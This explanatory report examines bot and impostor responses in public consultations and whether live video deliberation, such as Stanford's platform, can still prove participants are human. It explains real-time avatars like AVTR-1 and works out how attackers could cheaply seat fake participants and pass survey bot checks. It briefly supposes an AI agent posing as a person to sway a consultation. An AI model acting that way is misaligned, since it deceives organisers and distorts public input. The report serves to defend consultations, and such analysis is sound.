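# Live video deliberation as a check that participants are human, once real-time synthetic avatars mature

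## Fake responses in public consultations and what a live meeting is meant to prove

In a public consultation, a government, regulator or company asks the public for its views before making a decision. Most consultations run on web forms or email, so anyone can answer, and the organiser has little way of telling who did. Video deliberation is a slower kind of consultation in which participants discuss an issue live in small groups by video call. One method that suits this format is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they read briefings, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Organisers compare the two surveys to see what people think once they have had time to learn about the subject.

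Organisers of consultations on AI also like video because a face that answers in real time looks like evidence that a person is there. Deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that AI software has made or altered to pass for real ones, weaken that evidence because the software now runs fast enough to work during a live call. How much a live meeting still proves depends on what the organiser wants it to prove. This section starts with fraud in written consultations, the problem that organisers hope a live meeting will solve.

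### The UK vaping consultation of 2023

In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care opened an eight-week consultation on plans to stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, and to curb vaping by children, partly through restrictions on disposable vapes. The department received 118,756 responses. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), automated programs had sent 90,835 of them, and officials analysed the remaining 27,921.

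Three years later, two public health researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, calculated how the bots would have changed the result. Their short report appeared in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes it in detail. Among the responses that officials accepted, 79.6% of those who answered the question supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response as genuine, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose them. Gilmore's university, the University of Bath, wrote in *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) that no earlier peer-reviewed work had documented large-scale bot interference in an official health policy consultation.

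All but two of the 90,835 bot responses covered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. None included a written comment, although the form had 27 comment boxes. Officials caught them because the data did not match the path a person takes when filling in the form by hand, and because many identical responses arrived at high speed from a small number of IP addresses (the network addresses from which devices connect). A sender who had varied the answers, submitted them more slowly and used more addresses would have removed most of those signs.

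The sender also used more than five times as many bots as would have been needed to push apparent support below half. If a share *p* of genuine respondents supports a measure, an attacker needs about 2*p* − 1 fake opponents per genuine respondent to do this. With *p* at 79.6%, that is 0.59 fakes per genuine respondent, or roughly 16,000 in this consultation. A smaller, better disguised set of fake responses could have reversed the headline result with much less risk of discovery.

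Nobody has established who the sender was. Maani and Gilmore wrote that they could not attribute source, intent or commercial sponsorship from the information they had. They thought the volume and uniform direction of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign. They also pointed to an earlier UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns.

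It is equally unclear whether AI played any part. Some press coverage mentioned AI bots, but a short script without a language model would have been enough to tick three boxes. Maani and Gilmore do not name the technology, and they could not check the department's sorting. Officials refused their first request under the Freedom of Information Act on grounds of cost, refused a narrower one because they considered the metadata exempt, and finally released a summary table and a file containing only the answers. The figure of 90,835 therefore rests on the department's own short description of its method, though the near-identical answers make it believable.

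### California and Washington State

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign that broadband companies funded to support the repeal and 7.7 million from one college student who opposed it.

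More recent American cases are harder to classify than the British one, because they mix real people and real names with messages that the supposed senders say they did not send. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

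Public records later tied the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The Los Angeles Times reported the story, which also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. The district's cybersecurity staff had been suspicious and had written to a small sample of the senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised a message. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it.

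Three denials are enough to show that some of the emails were impostures, but too few to estimate how many. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of disowned messages would run from about 15% to about 95%, and people who are angry at finding their name on a letter may well be the most likely to write back. The district itself said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion. CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had told a trade magazine that the messages came from outreach to over half a million people in the region, and Klink said the campaign had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns.

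The headline's claim that the comments "swayed" the decision is plausible but unproven. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments, a meeting attended by about 250 people in person or online, and a federal prosecutor's warning of legal action. But the margin was two votes, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie, and nobody can rule out the emails as the cause.

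How CiviClick used AI in this campaign is also unclear. Its website offers AI help with writing custom letters in place of the form letters that such campaigns used to send. Identical answers exposed the British bots, and a program that words every letter differently removes that clue.

In February 2026, Washington State's legislature was considering a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million. Residents can sign in online as "pro" or "con" on a bill, and legislators see the totals. Con sign-ins far outnumbered pro sign-ins on the tax. Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigns for the tax, then reported 15,573 duplicate names among the con sign-ins for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing. It said that some of these were probably common names, but that others recurred 50 or even 100 times.

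The technology news site GeekWire reported that the group had confirmed more than 100 sign-ins as fraudulent. One used the name of Victoria Hunt, a state senator who sponsored the bill. Another put Adam Glickman, a union official who supports the tax, on record against it at 4:32 in the morning, when he was asleep at home. In the Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), Berg, who chaired the committee, spoke of potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. Her initial count, reported in the Everett Post, was over 19,000 duplicates. That count came from a text search for repeated names, which committee staff ran after nearly 200 people contacted the committee about fake sign-ins, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. Such a search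 misses fake sign-ins whose names appear only once and flags different people who share a name.

Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) counted the two sets of duplicates as fake AI comments. The data do not support that, because they show only repeated names, an unknown share of them fraudulent, and do not indicate how anyone produced the comments.

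*The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, took the opposite side. It ran the same tests on supporters and opponents among all 123,289 sign-ins for the House hearing and found odd patterns at night in both groups. About 2,800 names on the "con" side appeared only overnight, spread over several nights. On the "pro" side, 934 sign-ins arrived in one five-hour stretch before dawn with no repeated names, although a simulation had predicted about 60 repeats. After the overnight-only "con" names and the "pro" burst were removed, 90,408 distinct names remained against the tax and 9,112 for it.

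Parts of that analysis are weak. The simulation drew on a record in which some people had signed in more than once, so it probably overstated how often a name recurs among 934 separate people. The post also counts a name as "legitimate" if it appears at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., so a forged name entered during those hours would qualify. The main argument holds despite these faults, because counting only distinct names removes every duplicate and the opposition still leads by ten to one. But neither side can say how many of those names belong to people who signed in themselves. Berg made the same complaint in a statement, saying the forgers' work had "called into question every sign in on this bill".

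A dispute in Europe later in 2026 was more about whether real people had consented than whether they existed. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* covered an investigation by the broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer, which alleged that the tobacco company had used AI to produce hundreds of "citizen" responses to a European Commission consultation on vapes and other tobacco products. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, reported that the investigators put the share at about 30% of all responses. The company rejected the accusation and said it was "committed to facilitating participation". If that reply is accurate, the responses came from real citizens, and the dispute is over whose opinions the Commission received.

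### Why consultations on AI are exposed

None of these consultations dealt with AI policy. The case for expecting the same trouble there is an inference from motive and means.

A rule on tobacco, gas appliances or very high incomes puts a large cost on a few parties who can afford a campaign, which gives them a motive to fake public responses. A rule on AI does the same to a few developers. People who want strict rules also have motives to fake them. The student who sent millions of comments in 2017 was working against the broadband companies, and some of the strangest sign-ins in Washington favoured the tax on very high incomes.

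The tools for faking responses are more readily available here than in any of the other cases, because the firms that a rule would bind make them. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps without supervision, could also find a consultation, register an account and submit an answer. It might do so because its user wants a rule defeated, or because the answer serves some aim that the model acquired in training. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can have a stake in such a rule in a sense that ought to count, but organisers do not have to settle the question. A consultation meant to find out what people think gives a wrong result whenever it counts an agent as a person, whatever the agent's reasons were. Organisers who want to hear from AI systems can invite them openly and count their answers separately.

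The loss of trust that Berg described would also be worse. Suppose a regulator adopted a lenient rule after a consultation, and it then emerged that AI systems had supplied a tenth of the answers. The result might have been the same without them, but few of the people who wanted a stricter rule would believe that.

### Four things a check may prove

An organiser who calls a participant "verified" can mean any of four things. Presence means that a living person is there. Uniqueness means that the person holds only one seat. Eligibility means that the person is the one the organiser invited. Authorship means that the views are the person's own. Ordinary checks prove only one of these, as some of the cases above show.

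Washington's sign-in page had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. Senator John Braun, who opposed the tax, dismissed talk of bots because, he said, the legislature blocks them. At best, a CAPTCHA shows that a person is present. Commercial services pay workers to solve the puzzles by hand and submit the forms, at $1 to $3 per thousand according to Unmitigated Risk. If one worker fills in a thousand forms in a day, the page has no way to detect that they all came from the same person.

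Suppose staff at a town hall consultation check for uniqueness by fingerprinting everyone at the door, and find no two prints alike. Nobody has come in twice, but the check would not stop someone who had taken a neighbour's invitation or someone a company had paid to attend.

A bank checks eligibility when it compares a customer's passport with a photograph. An organiser could check every invited participant the same way a week before a video meeting. But if one of them logs in on the day and then hands the laptop to a cousin, the organiser has not checked the person on screen, even though the passport check was sound.

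The air district tested authorship by writing to its commenters. A reply of "yes, I wrote that, and I meant it" is decent evidence that the sender holds the view, but the same person may have written from three addresses or may live in another state. Authorship is also the hardest of the four to define. The three people who had never heard of their letters were not the authors in any sense. But a resident who opposes a fee on gas heaters and lets a program draft the letter is still its author in the sense that matters to a consultation, because the resident held the opinion before the program wrote the text.

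### Four kinds of intruder

The same distinctions apply to a video call, where there are four main kinds of false participant. Two of them involve a synthetic participant, meaning a face and voice that software generates or alters during a live call, whether a person or a program controls them.

An autonomous avatar is a synthetic participant whose words and movements come from an AI model rather than a human performer. People have been mistaking chatbots for humans in written conversation for some time, and an autonomous avatar gives the chatbot a face and a voice.

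Face-swap software replaces a live operator's face on camera with another while keeping their movements. By using a different face for each login, one operator can hold several seats. This is the video version of what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one actor takes part under many identities. Each extra seat is also a puppeted account, which means it appears to belong to an independent person but someone else controls it.

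An impostor takes the place of somebody the organiser invited. The impostor may need a face swap if the organiser has a photograph of the real invitee, or no disguise if nobody has ever seen that person. Whoever signed in as Senator Hunt did the same thing on paper.

A human front is a real participant who speaks for an AI system or for whoever is paying them. The UK's health department tried to deal with the paid kind by requiring every respondent to declare any link to the tobacco industry. Links came to light in 307 responses, whose views officials summarised but disregarded when deciding policy. The method depends on respondents telling the truth. The department also did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry, which had at least as much to lose from a ban on disposable vapes.

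The table shows which of the four properties each intruder has. "Holds" means the intruder really has the property, so even a perfect test for it would let the intruder through.

| Intruder | Presence | Uniqueness | Eligibility | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous avatar | Fails | Fails if one actor runs several | Fails, unless an invited person lent it the seat | Fails |
| Operator behind a face swap, several seats | Holds, though the face on screen is not the operator's | Fails | Fails for every seat but one at most | One person's views, counted several times |
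| Impostor | Holds | Holds | Fails | Can hold, for the wrong person |
| Human front | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Only the autonomous avatar fails in the presence column. Even a flawless check that a living person is on the call would stop only that kind of intruder. It might stop the face swap too if it also detected that the visible face does not belong to the person behind it.

Any test will sometimes let a fake participant in (false acceptance) or turn a genuine one away (false rejection), and tightening it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Because most applicants are genuine, even a low rate of false rejection can exclude many people. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are fake and a test errs 5% of the time in each direction, it stops nine or ten of the fakes and turns away about 50 genuine people, so roughly five in six of those it rejects are genuine. These rejections matter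 in a consultation because the organiser wants a fair picture of the public, and the test may reject some groups more often than others. Open web forms already miss some groups. People aged 75 and over made up 2.4% of the individuals who answered the UK consultation and 8.7% of the population, and requiring a camera is unlikely to raise their share.

### What live video adds to the price of a fake seat

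The argument for holding the consultation live is mainly that it makes fake participation more expensive. At $1 to $3 per thousand forms, all 90,835 of the British responses would have cost less than $300, even if the website had used a CAPTCHA and people had solved it by hand. Forgery is still possible in a video meeting, but each fake participant takes up hours of somebody's time. If the meeting lasts eight hours over a weekend and the attacker pays people $15 an hour to sit in it, each seat costs $120, at least 40,000 times the price of a form.

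A meeting of fixed size also limits fakes, because each one has to take a genuine participant's place, whereas an attacker can keep adding fakes to a web form for as long as it stays open. If a share *p* of genuine participants support a measure and fakes who oppose it fill a share *f* of the seats, apparent support falls to (1 − *f*) × *p*. To bring the 79.6% support in the British consultation below half, fakes would have to fill more than 37% of the seats, or at least 112 in a meeting of 300.

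At $120 each, however, those 112 seats cost about $13,000, which is little to an industry with a product at stake, so wages alone protect very little. The larger obstacles are getting the seats and keeping up the deception. If the organiser picks participants by random invitation, the attacker needs 112 invitations that went to other people. Each seat then needs a face, a voice and a life story that hold up through hours of conversation with strangers and a moderator, and one conspicuous slip can lead the organiser to the rest. A forger of web forms runs no comparable risk, as shown by the British sender, who made many mistakes and remains unidentified.

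Two considerations weaken the argument. First, a false seat is more useful to an attacker than a false form, which only adds one to a total. A persuasive participant in a group of ten has several hours to influence the other nine, and in a deliberative poll any opinions that shift as a result go into the final survey as genuine ones. Second, an attacker who wants influence but doesn't need a majority needs far fewer than 112 seats.

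The price is also based on one person filling each seat for the whole meeting. An operator who runs three mostly silent participants in three different groups cuts the wage bill by two thirds. One who has an AI model do the listening and talking nearly eliminates it, and the remaining expenses for a false seat are getting the invitation and running the model, along with the risk that somebody notices.

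## How an online video deliberation recruits and admits its participants

Taiwan's government, Meta and a group of six technology companies have all consulted the public on AI through the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which a team at Stanford University built for deliberative polls. The platform runs in a web browser, sorts participants into small video groups and uses an automated moderator instead of a human one. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people took part on it between 2018 and 2025. Anyone trying to place a fake participant in one of these consultations has to get through the organiser's recruitment and then the platform's login.

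At Meta's forum, held over a weekend in October 2023, participants discussed what principles should guide AI chatbots, including how human they should seem and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants, with 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose after the discussions in all four countries, by between 4.1 points (Brazil) and 8.8 points (Spain).

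Taiwan's poll took place on one afternoon in March 2024 and covered how large online platforms should use AI to keep information accurate and traceable. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 447 people attended both sessions and the final sample was 436.

Two more polls followed in the autumn of 2025. One tested opinion on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, in October. Gelauff and colleagues list 186 people for the same poll and date it to September, and neither source explains the difference. In the other poll, in November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Cohere,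 Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft helped organise it. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier ones if the user had to approve the final step, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. The lab announced a larger successor for 2026 but does not seem to have published results yet. Its *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page for a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum.

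### One participant's path

Suppose a woman in Taichung, in central Taiwan, accepts one of the ministry's invitations. The table lists the steps she might go through, what the organisers learn at each, and which of the four properties that knowledge supports.

| Step | What the organisers learn | Property it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random text message | Somebody holds this phone number | Eligibility, and uniqueness if each person has one number |
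| Sign-up form and first survey | Her age, home and job, as she states them | Eligibility, on her word |
| Login and technical check | Somebody has the link and a working browser | Eligibility, if the account belongs to an invited person |
| Group discussion | A voice, and perhaps a face | Presence |
| Expert session | Nothing new | None |
| Second survey | Somebody with the same account answered again | None |
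| Payment, if there is one | Where the money goes | Uniqueness, if the organisers compare payees |

Taiwan's digital ministry recruited participants by sending 200,000 text messages from 111, a short number that the government uses for official messages. Each message asked the recipient to sign up through a link on a government web address. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) describes the recipients' phone numbers as randomly generated. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, called the method a "lottocracy" and compared the recipients to jurors.

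Jurors have to turn up, though, and almost everybody ignored the text. The ministry received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.88%.

Phone numbers also don't match people one to one, and someone with two numbers has two chances of an invitation. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that slightly more than 10 million mobile accounts, 33.7% of the total, had switched to 5G by November 2024. That implies about 30 million accounts in Taiwan, which has some 23 million people.

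People could reach the sign-up form without being picked in the lottery. The ministry also wanted people who work in digital industries, so it sent the same survey link to digital and news media companies or shared it on social networks. On Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers check messages that the public reports, one volunteer judged the text message genuine partly because the ministry's public web page led to the same form. The organisers could have identified people they had not texted by comparing the phone numbers on the forms with the numbers they had texted, but the ministry does not mention this check in its account of its method.

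The organisers then used stratified sampling to choose among the people who had replied, drawing at random within categories of gender, age and place of residence so that the participants would match the population. They also wanted about half the participants to need a computer or the internet at work, because a national survey had found that 53.6% of employees do.

They missed that target by a wide margin, since 92.7% of the final participants said they needed one. About 88% had a college degree or more, although Tang has said the group mirrored the population by education as well. No resident of the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. These gaps help an attacker because applicants describe themselves on the form, and an applicant who claims to be a farmer on Kinmen fills a category for which the organisers have almost nobody. Weighting can increase the attacker's influence,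 because it counts the answers of scarce groups more heavily.

### The login and the camera

On the day, the woman in Taichung opens a link in her browser. Gelauff and colleagues describe two kinds of login for participants. A "normal user" has a username and password, while a "guest" types in a username, a screen name and a "real name". They put "real name" in quotation marks and describe no check of it against a document. They also note that one person may end up with several usernames, for example by changing device or mistyping an email address. These accidental duplicates complicate data analysis, and they also mean that the login does not show that each username belongs to a different person.

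The platform does not require a camera either. Since April 2020 it has shown a placeholder image for anyone without a working video stream, at first a symbol and since May 2025 a tree. It only began recording when participants turn their cameras on and off in November 2025, so there is no such log of how many people appeared on screen, or for how long, in the Taiwan poll or Meta's 2023 forum. An organiser can still ask everyone to keep their camera on, but this safeguard depends on staff watching the rooms and enforcing the rule.

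There are good reasons for this leniency. The designers wanted more of the public to take part, and every check makes that harder. Some people have slow connections or no quiet room at home, and the discussion seems to work without video. A 2025 trial in Nepal compared groups that used the platform with sound only with groups that met in person, and opinions shifted in mostly similar ways. Gelauff and colleagues also cite a 2015 review that concluded that identifying participants in online debate makes it more civil but may put some people off.

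After participants log in, the software plays instructions and invites them to introduce themselves and try the speaking button. This serves as the technical check, because organisers learn that a participant's microphone works if that person chooses to speak.

### Ten people and an automated moderator

The platform waits until enough people have arrived and then assigns them at random to rooms of about ten. This makes it hard for accomplices to get into the same room. Accomplices who all logged in late would still have a fair chance of meeting, because latecomers tend to end up in the same few rooms.

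Participants speak one at a time, clicking a button to join a queue that everyone can see, and each turn lasts 45 seconds by default. The speaker's picture grows while the others stay at thumbnail size. In an hour, a group of ten has at most six minutes of speech per person, and less in practice because instructions and videos take up some of the time. Based on figures from Gelauff and colleagues, participants in the Taiwan poll spent an average of about an hour and a quarter in the small groups, out of two hours scheduled. For Meta's forum, the average was about two hours out of 3.8 scheduled. A face-swapping operator or an autonomous avatar therefore has to look convincing at full size for only a few minutes in total.

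The format also makes it easy to read out somebody else's words. A participant who can see three people ahead in the queue has a couple of minutes to type the topic into a chatbot and get an answer. This is one reason a live conversation is weaker evidence here that a speaker's words are their own than it would be in person, where people interrupt and ask each other what they meant.

Participants can also stay silent. The software normally prompts anyone who has not spoken for about three minutes, but it does not require them to speak. Between February 2025 and February 2026, a fault kept these prompts from appearing on screen, although the system logged them as shown. The US poll and the industry forum both took place in that period, so silent accounts in them faced even less pressure to speak than the designers intended.

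A few administrators and helpers supervise a typical event. They can enter a room unseen, read a running transcript, and look up each participant's browser and device. The device records could reveal that one operator is controlling several participants, though Gelauff and colleagues mention them as a help with technical faults. Participants can report each other for abuse, going off topic, technical problems or an "other" reason, and they would have to choose "other" to report a suspected fake. The platform's AI tools transcribe speech, flag toxic language and track which arguments a group has neglected. None of these tools checks for fake participants, and it is doubtful that a busy supervisor would reliably spot one among the 44 groups in Taiwan or the 166 in Meta's forum.

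### Experts, the second survey and payment

Towards the end of a session, each group member can propose a question for a panel of experts. The members rank the proposals, and the software sends the two with the highest scores to the panel. In Taiwan, eight experts answered questions from the groups. The organisers check nothing at this stage, so a false participant who can write a good question could influence what several hundred people hear the experts discuss.

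The woman in Taichung then fills in the second survey. Stanford's analysts normally count only people who completed both surveys. Gelauff and colleagues report that 468 people entered a room in the Taiwan poll, 447 attended both sessions, and 436 were in the final sample. Matching the two surveys shows that one account stayed to the end, but not that the same person used it throughout.

Many organisers pay their participants. An organiser could learn the most for the least effort at this step, because three participants whose payments go to one bank account are probably controlled by one person or employer. Payment comes after the event but before publication, so the organiser could still remove those participants' answers. A careful attacker would use separate accounts, which would take some extra money or effort.

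### What the lottery is worth

Few of these steps would hinder a determined impostor, so most of the protection has to come from the random invitation. We can estimate how much it provides.

Suppose an attacker controls *k* of the *F* mobile numbers in a country and answers every invitation, while genuine people reply at a rate *r*. If invitations go to random numbers, the fake share of the replies is about *k* / (*k* + *rF*).

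For Taiwan, *F* is about 30 million and *r* is 0.0088. An attacker with 10,000 numbers holds 0.03% of the total. Of the 200,000 messages, about 67 would reach the attacker's phones, and the attacker would answer all of them. The organisers would also receive roughly 1,760 genuine replies, so fakes would make up 3.7% of the pool. If fake and genuine respondents were equally likely to be selected and to turn up, 16 of the 436 final participants would be fake.

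If these 16 fakes all opposed a proposal in the first survey and supported it in the second, they would add 16/436, or 3.7 points, to the measured rise in support. In its summary, the ministry highlighted a rise of 2.6 points, to 89%, in support for having large platforms use new technology to detect AI-generated content. That is a net change of about 11 people, so 16 coordinated fakes could have produced all of it even if no genuine participant had changed their answer.

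There is no sign that anyone did this in Taiwan, and the larger results would hold even if someone had. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, or about 120 people. But of the 15 policy questions for which the ministry reports a change in percentage points, six changed by less than 3.7 points. An attacker with one in every 3,000 of the country's phone numbers could produce changes of that size.

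Such a small share matters because the response rate is low. Each number that always replies counts for as much as 114 ordinary numbers. If 10% of the public had answered, the same 10,000 numbers would have yielded one or two seats. Absences on the day also increase the fakes' share of seats, because fakes always turn up. In Meta's forum, only 38.9% of the people invited ended up in the final sample. At that rate of attendance and Taiwan's rate of reply, the 16 fakes would become about 39.

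Even among real people, those who accept an invitation to an online deliberation may differ systematically from those who decline, as Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone point out in *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*. Organisers who use reminders and a decent fee to recruit reluctant invitees therefore get a more representative and more secure meeting.

Even with a response rate below 1%, the lottery makes it hard for an attacker to fill seats with fake participants. An attacker would need about 37% of the seats to overturn a majority as large as the one in the British vaping consultation, and about 156,000 phone numbers to get that share through Taiwan's text messages. Random selection therefore provides much of the protection against fakes that an organiser might attribute to the video call.

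### Open sign-up

An attacker who can apply without an invitation does not need thousands of phone numbers. In the example, the 10,000 numbers served only to produce 67 replies. If Taiwan's form had accepted anyone who found it on the ministry's website, 67 submissions under different names would have had the same effect, and about 1,040 would have made up 37% of the pool.

Many smaller events recruit in this way. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law advertised an online poll about AI in schools and invited any high school teacher to join. That is sensible for an educational exercise, but it would be a poor choice for a poll whose result a regulator or a company intends to act on. A lottery among the applicants doesn't help much, because the attacker can submit more applications. Each seat also carries more weight in a small group. In a group like the 52 participants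 from Colorado, one seat is worth nearly two percentage points.

### Paid panels and AI agents that answer surveys

Meta's forum used a recruitment method between random selection and open sign-up. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in the four countries from its opt-in panels, which are large pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It asked whether they would like to join an online discussion and would let Stanford have their email addresses, and 5,476 said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept most of the rest as a control group, who answered both surveys but did not join the discussions.

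Chang and colleagues describe in detail how YouGov weighted the results by age, gender, education and, in the United States, race. They don't explain in their chapter on recruitment how YouGov establishes who its members are, though the company may well make checks when people join.

Recruiting from a panel increases the share of fakes less than recruiting by cold text message does, because panel members have already agreed to answer questions. In the American part of the forum, YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, and 393 of them became participants. If 1% of those interviewed had been fake, and the fakes had always expressed interest and always attended, they would have taken about 7% of the seats, or 27 of the 393. For comparison, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4.6 points, or about 18 people. However, an attacker has some control over the share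 of fakes in an opt-in panel at the start, because unlike with random texts, anybody can apply to join, and can apply more than once.

The control group shows whether opinions would have changed without the discussion, for example because of something in the news, but it does not solve this problem. An attacker knows which accounts received an invitation and can have only those switch their answers. Comparing the two groups before the event would not expose the fakes either, because twenty-seven who start out sceptical would lower the participants' initial figure by only three or four points, while chance alone can produce a gap of about eight points between groups of 393 and 238.

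How many panel members are already fake is disputed. For years the main culprits were human. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that many researchers use for surveys, people living abroad posed as eligible respondents for the fee. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the survey researcher Leib Litman describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker accounts. "What looks like a bot is actually just a person," he said. A sold account has passed whatever checks the company made on its first owner, and the buyer would bring that clean record into a deliberative poll.

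AI agents can now do the same work without the person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys on its own and keeps its answers consistent with an invented background. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. These checks included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose machines.

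Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants to researchers, tested its own detector of AI responses. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific each completed the survey 25 times. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Andrew Gordon, who led the work at Prolific, said coverage of Westwood's paper had created a perception "extremely divorced from the reality on the ground".

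The two findings are compatible. Westwood showed that the usual questions no longer separate people from a purpose-built agent, and Prolific showed that a different kind of check can catch common chatbots. Prolific's check had no misses in 125 trials, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and an attacker who had studied the detector might do much better than an off-the-shelf assistant. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the answer, as do some of Westwood's critics. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks, and they disclose that Gordon, one of the five, works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it. There is strong evidence that agents can pass as survey respondents, but little evidence that many already do.

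In a deliberative poll, the live session filters out some of these accounts. A program that can only fill in questionnaires would complete the first survey, miss the session and drop out of the analysis. Nobody would notice its absence in a forum like Meta's, where six in ten invitees stayed away. To be counted in the result, it would have to log in, join the queue and talk for 45 seconds at a time. A synthetic voice would be enough with the camera off, but if the organiser requires cameras, the attacker also needs a synthetic face.

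## How real-time synthetic participants work

Synthetic participants are either face swaps or autonomous avatars, and the two need different software. Face-swap software measures a human performer's head position and expression in every frame and draws a different face to match. It may also change the voice. An autonomous avatar has no performer, so one or more AI models have to process what the other participants say, work out what to reply and when, and generate the speech and video.

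Avatars driven by a performer and avatars driven by sound share some components. LivePortrait, a program for animating photographs of faces, separates what a face looks like from how it moves. One part reduces the movement in each video frame to a short list of numbers, such as the angles of the head and the displacement of 21 points on the face. Another part redraws a photograph to match those numbers. If the numbers come from a camera pointed at a performer, the face in the photograph copies the performer's movements. An AI model can also produce the numbers from sound, without a performer.

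A performer also supplies the other abilities a discussion requires, such as knowing when to keep quiet and remembering what somebody said an hour ago. An avatar without a performer needs software for each of these, and some of that software is much better than the rest.

### AVTR-1, a face for an outside voice

*AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an avatar for live video conversation. The team released its model weights and code. The system produces only the picture and its timing, and the speech comes from a voice agent, an outside service that takes in speech and returns speech. The team connected the avatar to two commercial voice agents. OpenAI's Realtime API uses models that turn speech directly into speech, while Cartesia Line chains together speech recognition, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The voice agent detects when the other person has finished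 speaking, produces a reply, and signals the avatar to stop if the person starts talking again.

AVTR-1 animates a face to match the spoken reply, working in steps of 200 milliseconds. At each step, an audio encoder converts 200 milliseconds of sound into a form that the next model can use. The encoder also takes in the following 205 milliseconds, because it represents a sound much less accurately without what comes after it. The original encoder needed at least 400 milliseconds of future sound and about two seconds of past sound, too much for a live call, so the team retrained it to give similar results from shorter stretches.

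A motion model then generates five video frames, enough for 200 milliseconds. It describes each frame with 42 numbers, three for head rotation and 39 for the brows, eyes and mouth. Because it never handles pixels, it needs only 153 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. For context, it uses the last three seconds of the avatar's own movement and of sound from both people.

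The model uses flow matching. In training, the team mixed real movements *m* with random noise *ε* to get (1 − *t*)*ε* + *t**m*, with *t* varying between 0 and 1. The network learned to predict *m* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. In a live call, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in four steps to produce a new movement like those in the training recordings. LivePortrait then redraws one photograph five times to match that movement.

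The recordings showed pairs of people in unscripted conversation. Human annotators kept 1,472 of the team's initial 34,219 videos, and further filtering left 926 hours of video. Training the motion model took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia GH200 processor.

A mid-range gaming card can run an avatar in real time. To keep up, it has to generate each 200-millisecond stretch of video in less than 200 milliseconds. Nvidia's RTX 4060 Ti took 162 milliseconds and the older RTX 3070 took 180, but the cheaper RTX 4060 was too slow at 232. An L40S, a data-centre card, took 71, fast enough to run two avatars at once.

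### How the avatar listens

In a group of ten, a participant spends most of the time listening, so a convincing avatar has to look right while it is silent. AVTR-1's motion model receives two audio tracks, one of the avatar's speech and one of the other person's. When only the other person is speaking, the model generates the head, eye and brow movements that tended to accompany that kind of audio in its training recordings. The model runs throughout the call, so the face does not freeze between replies.

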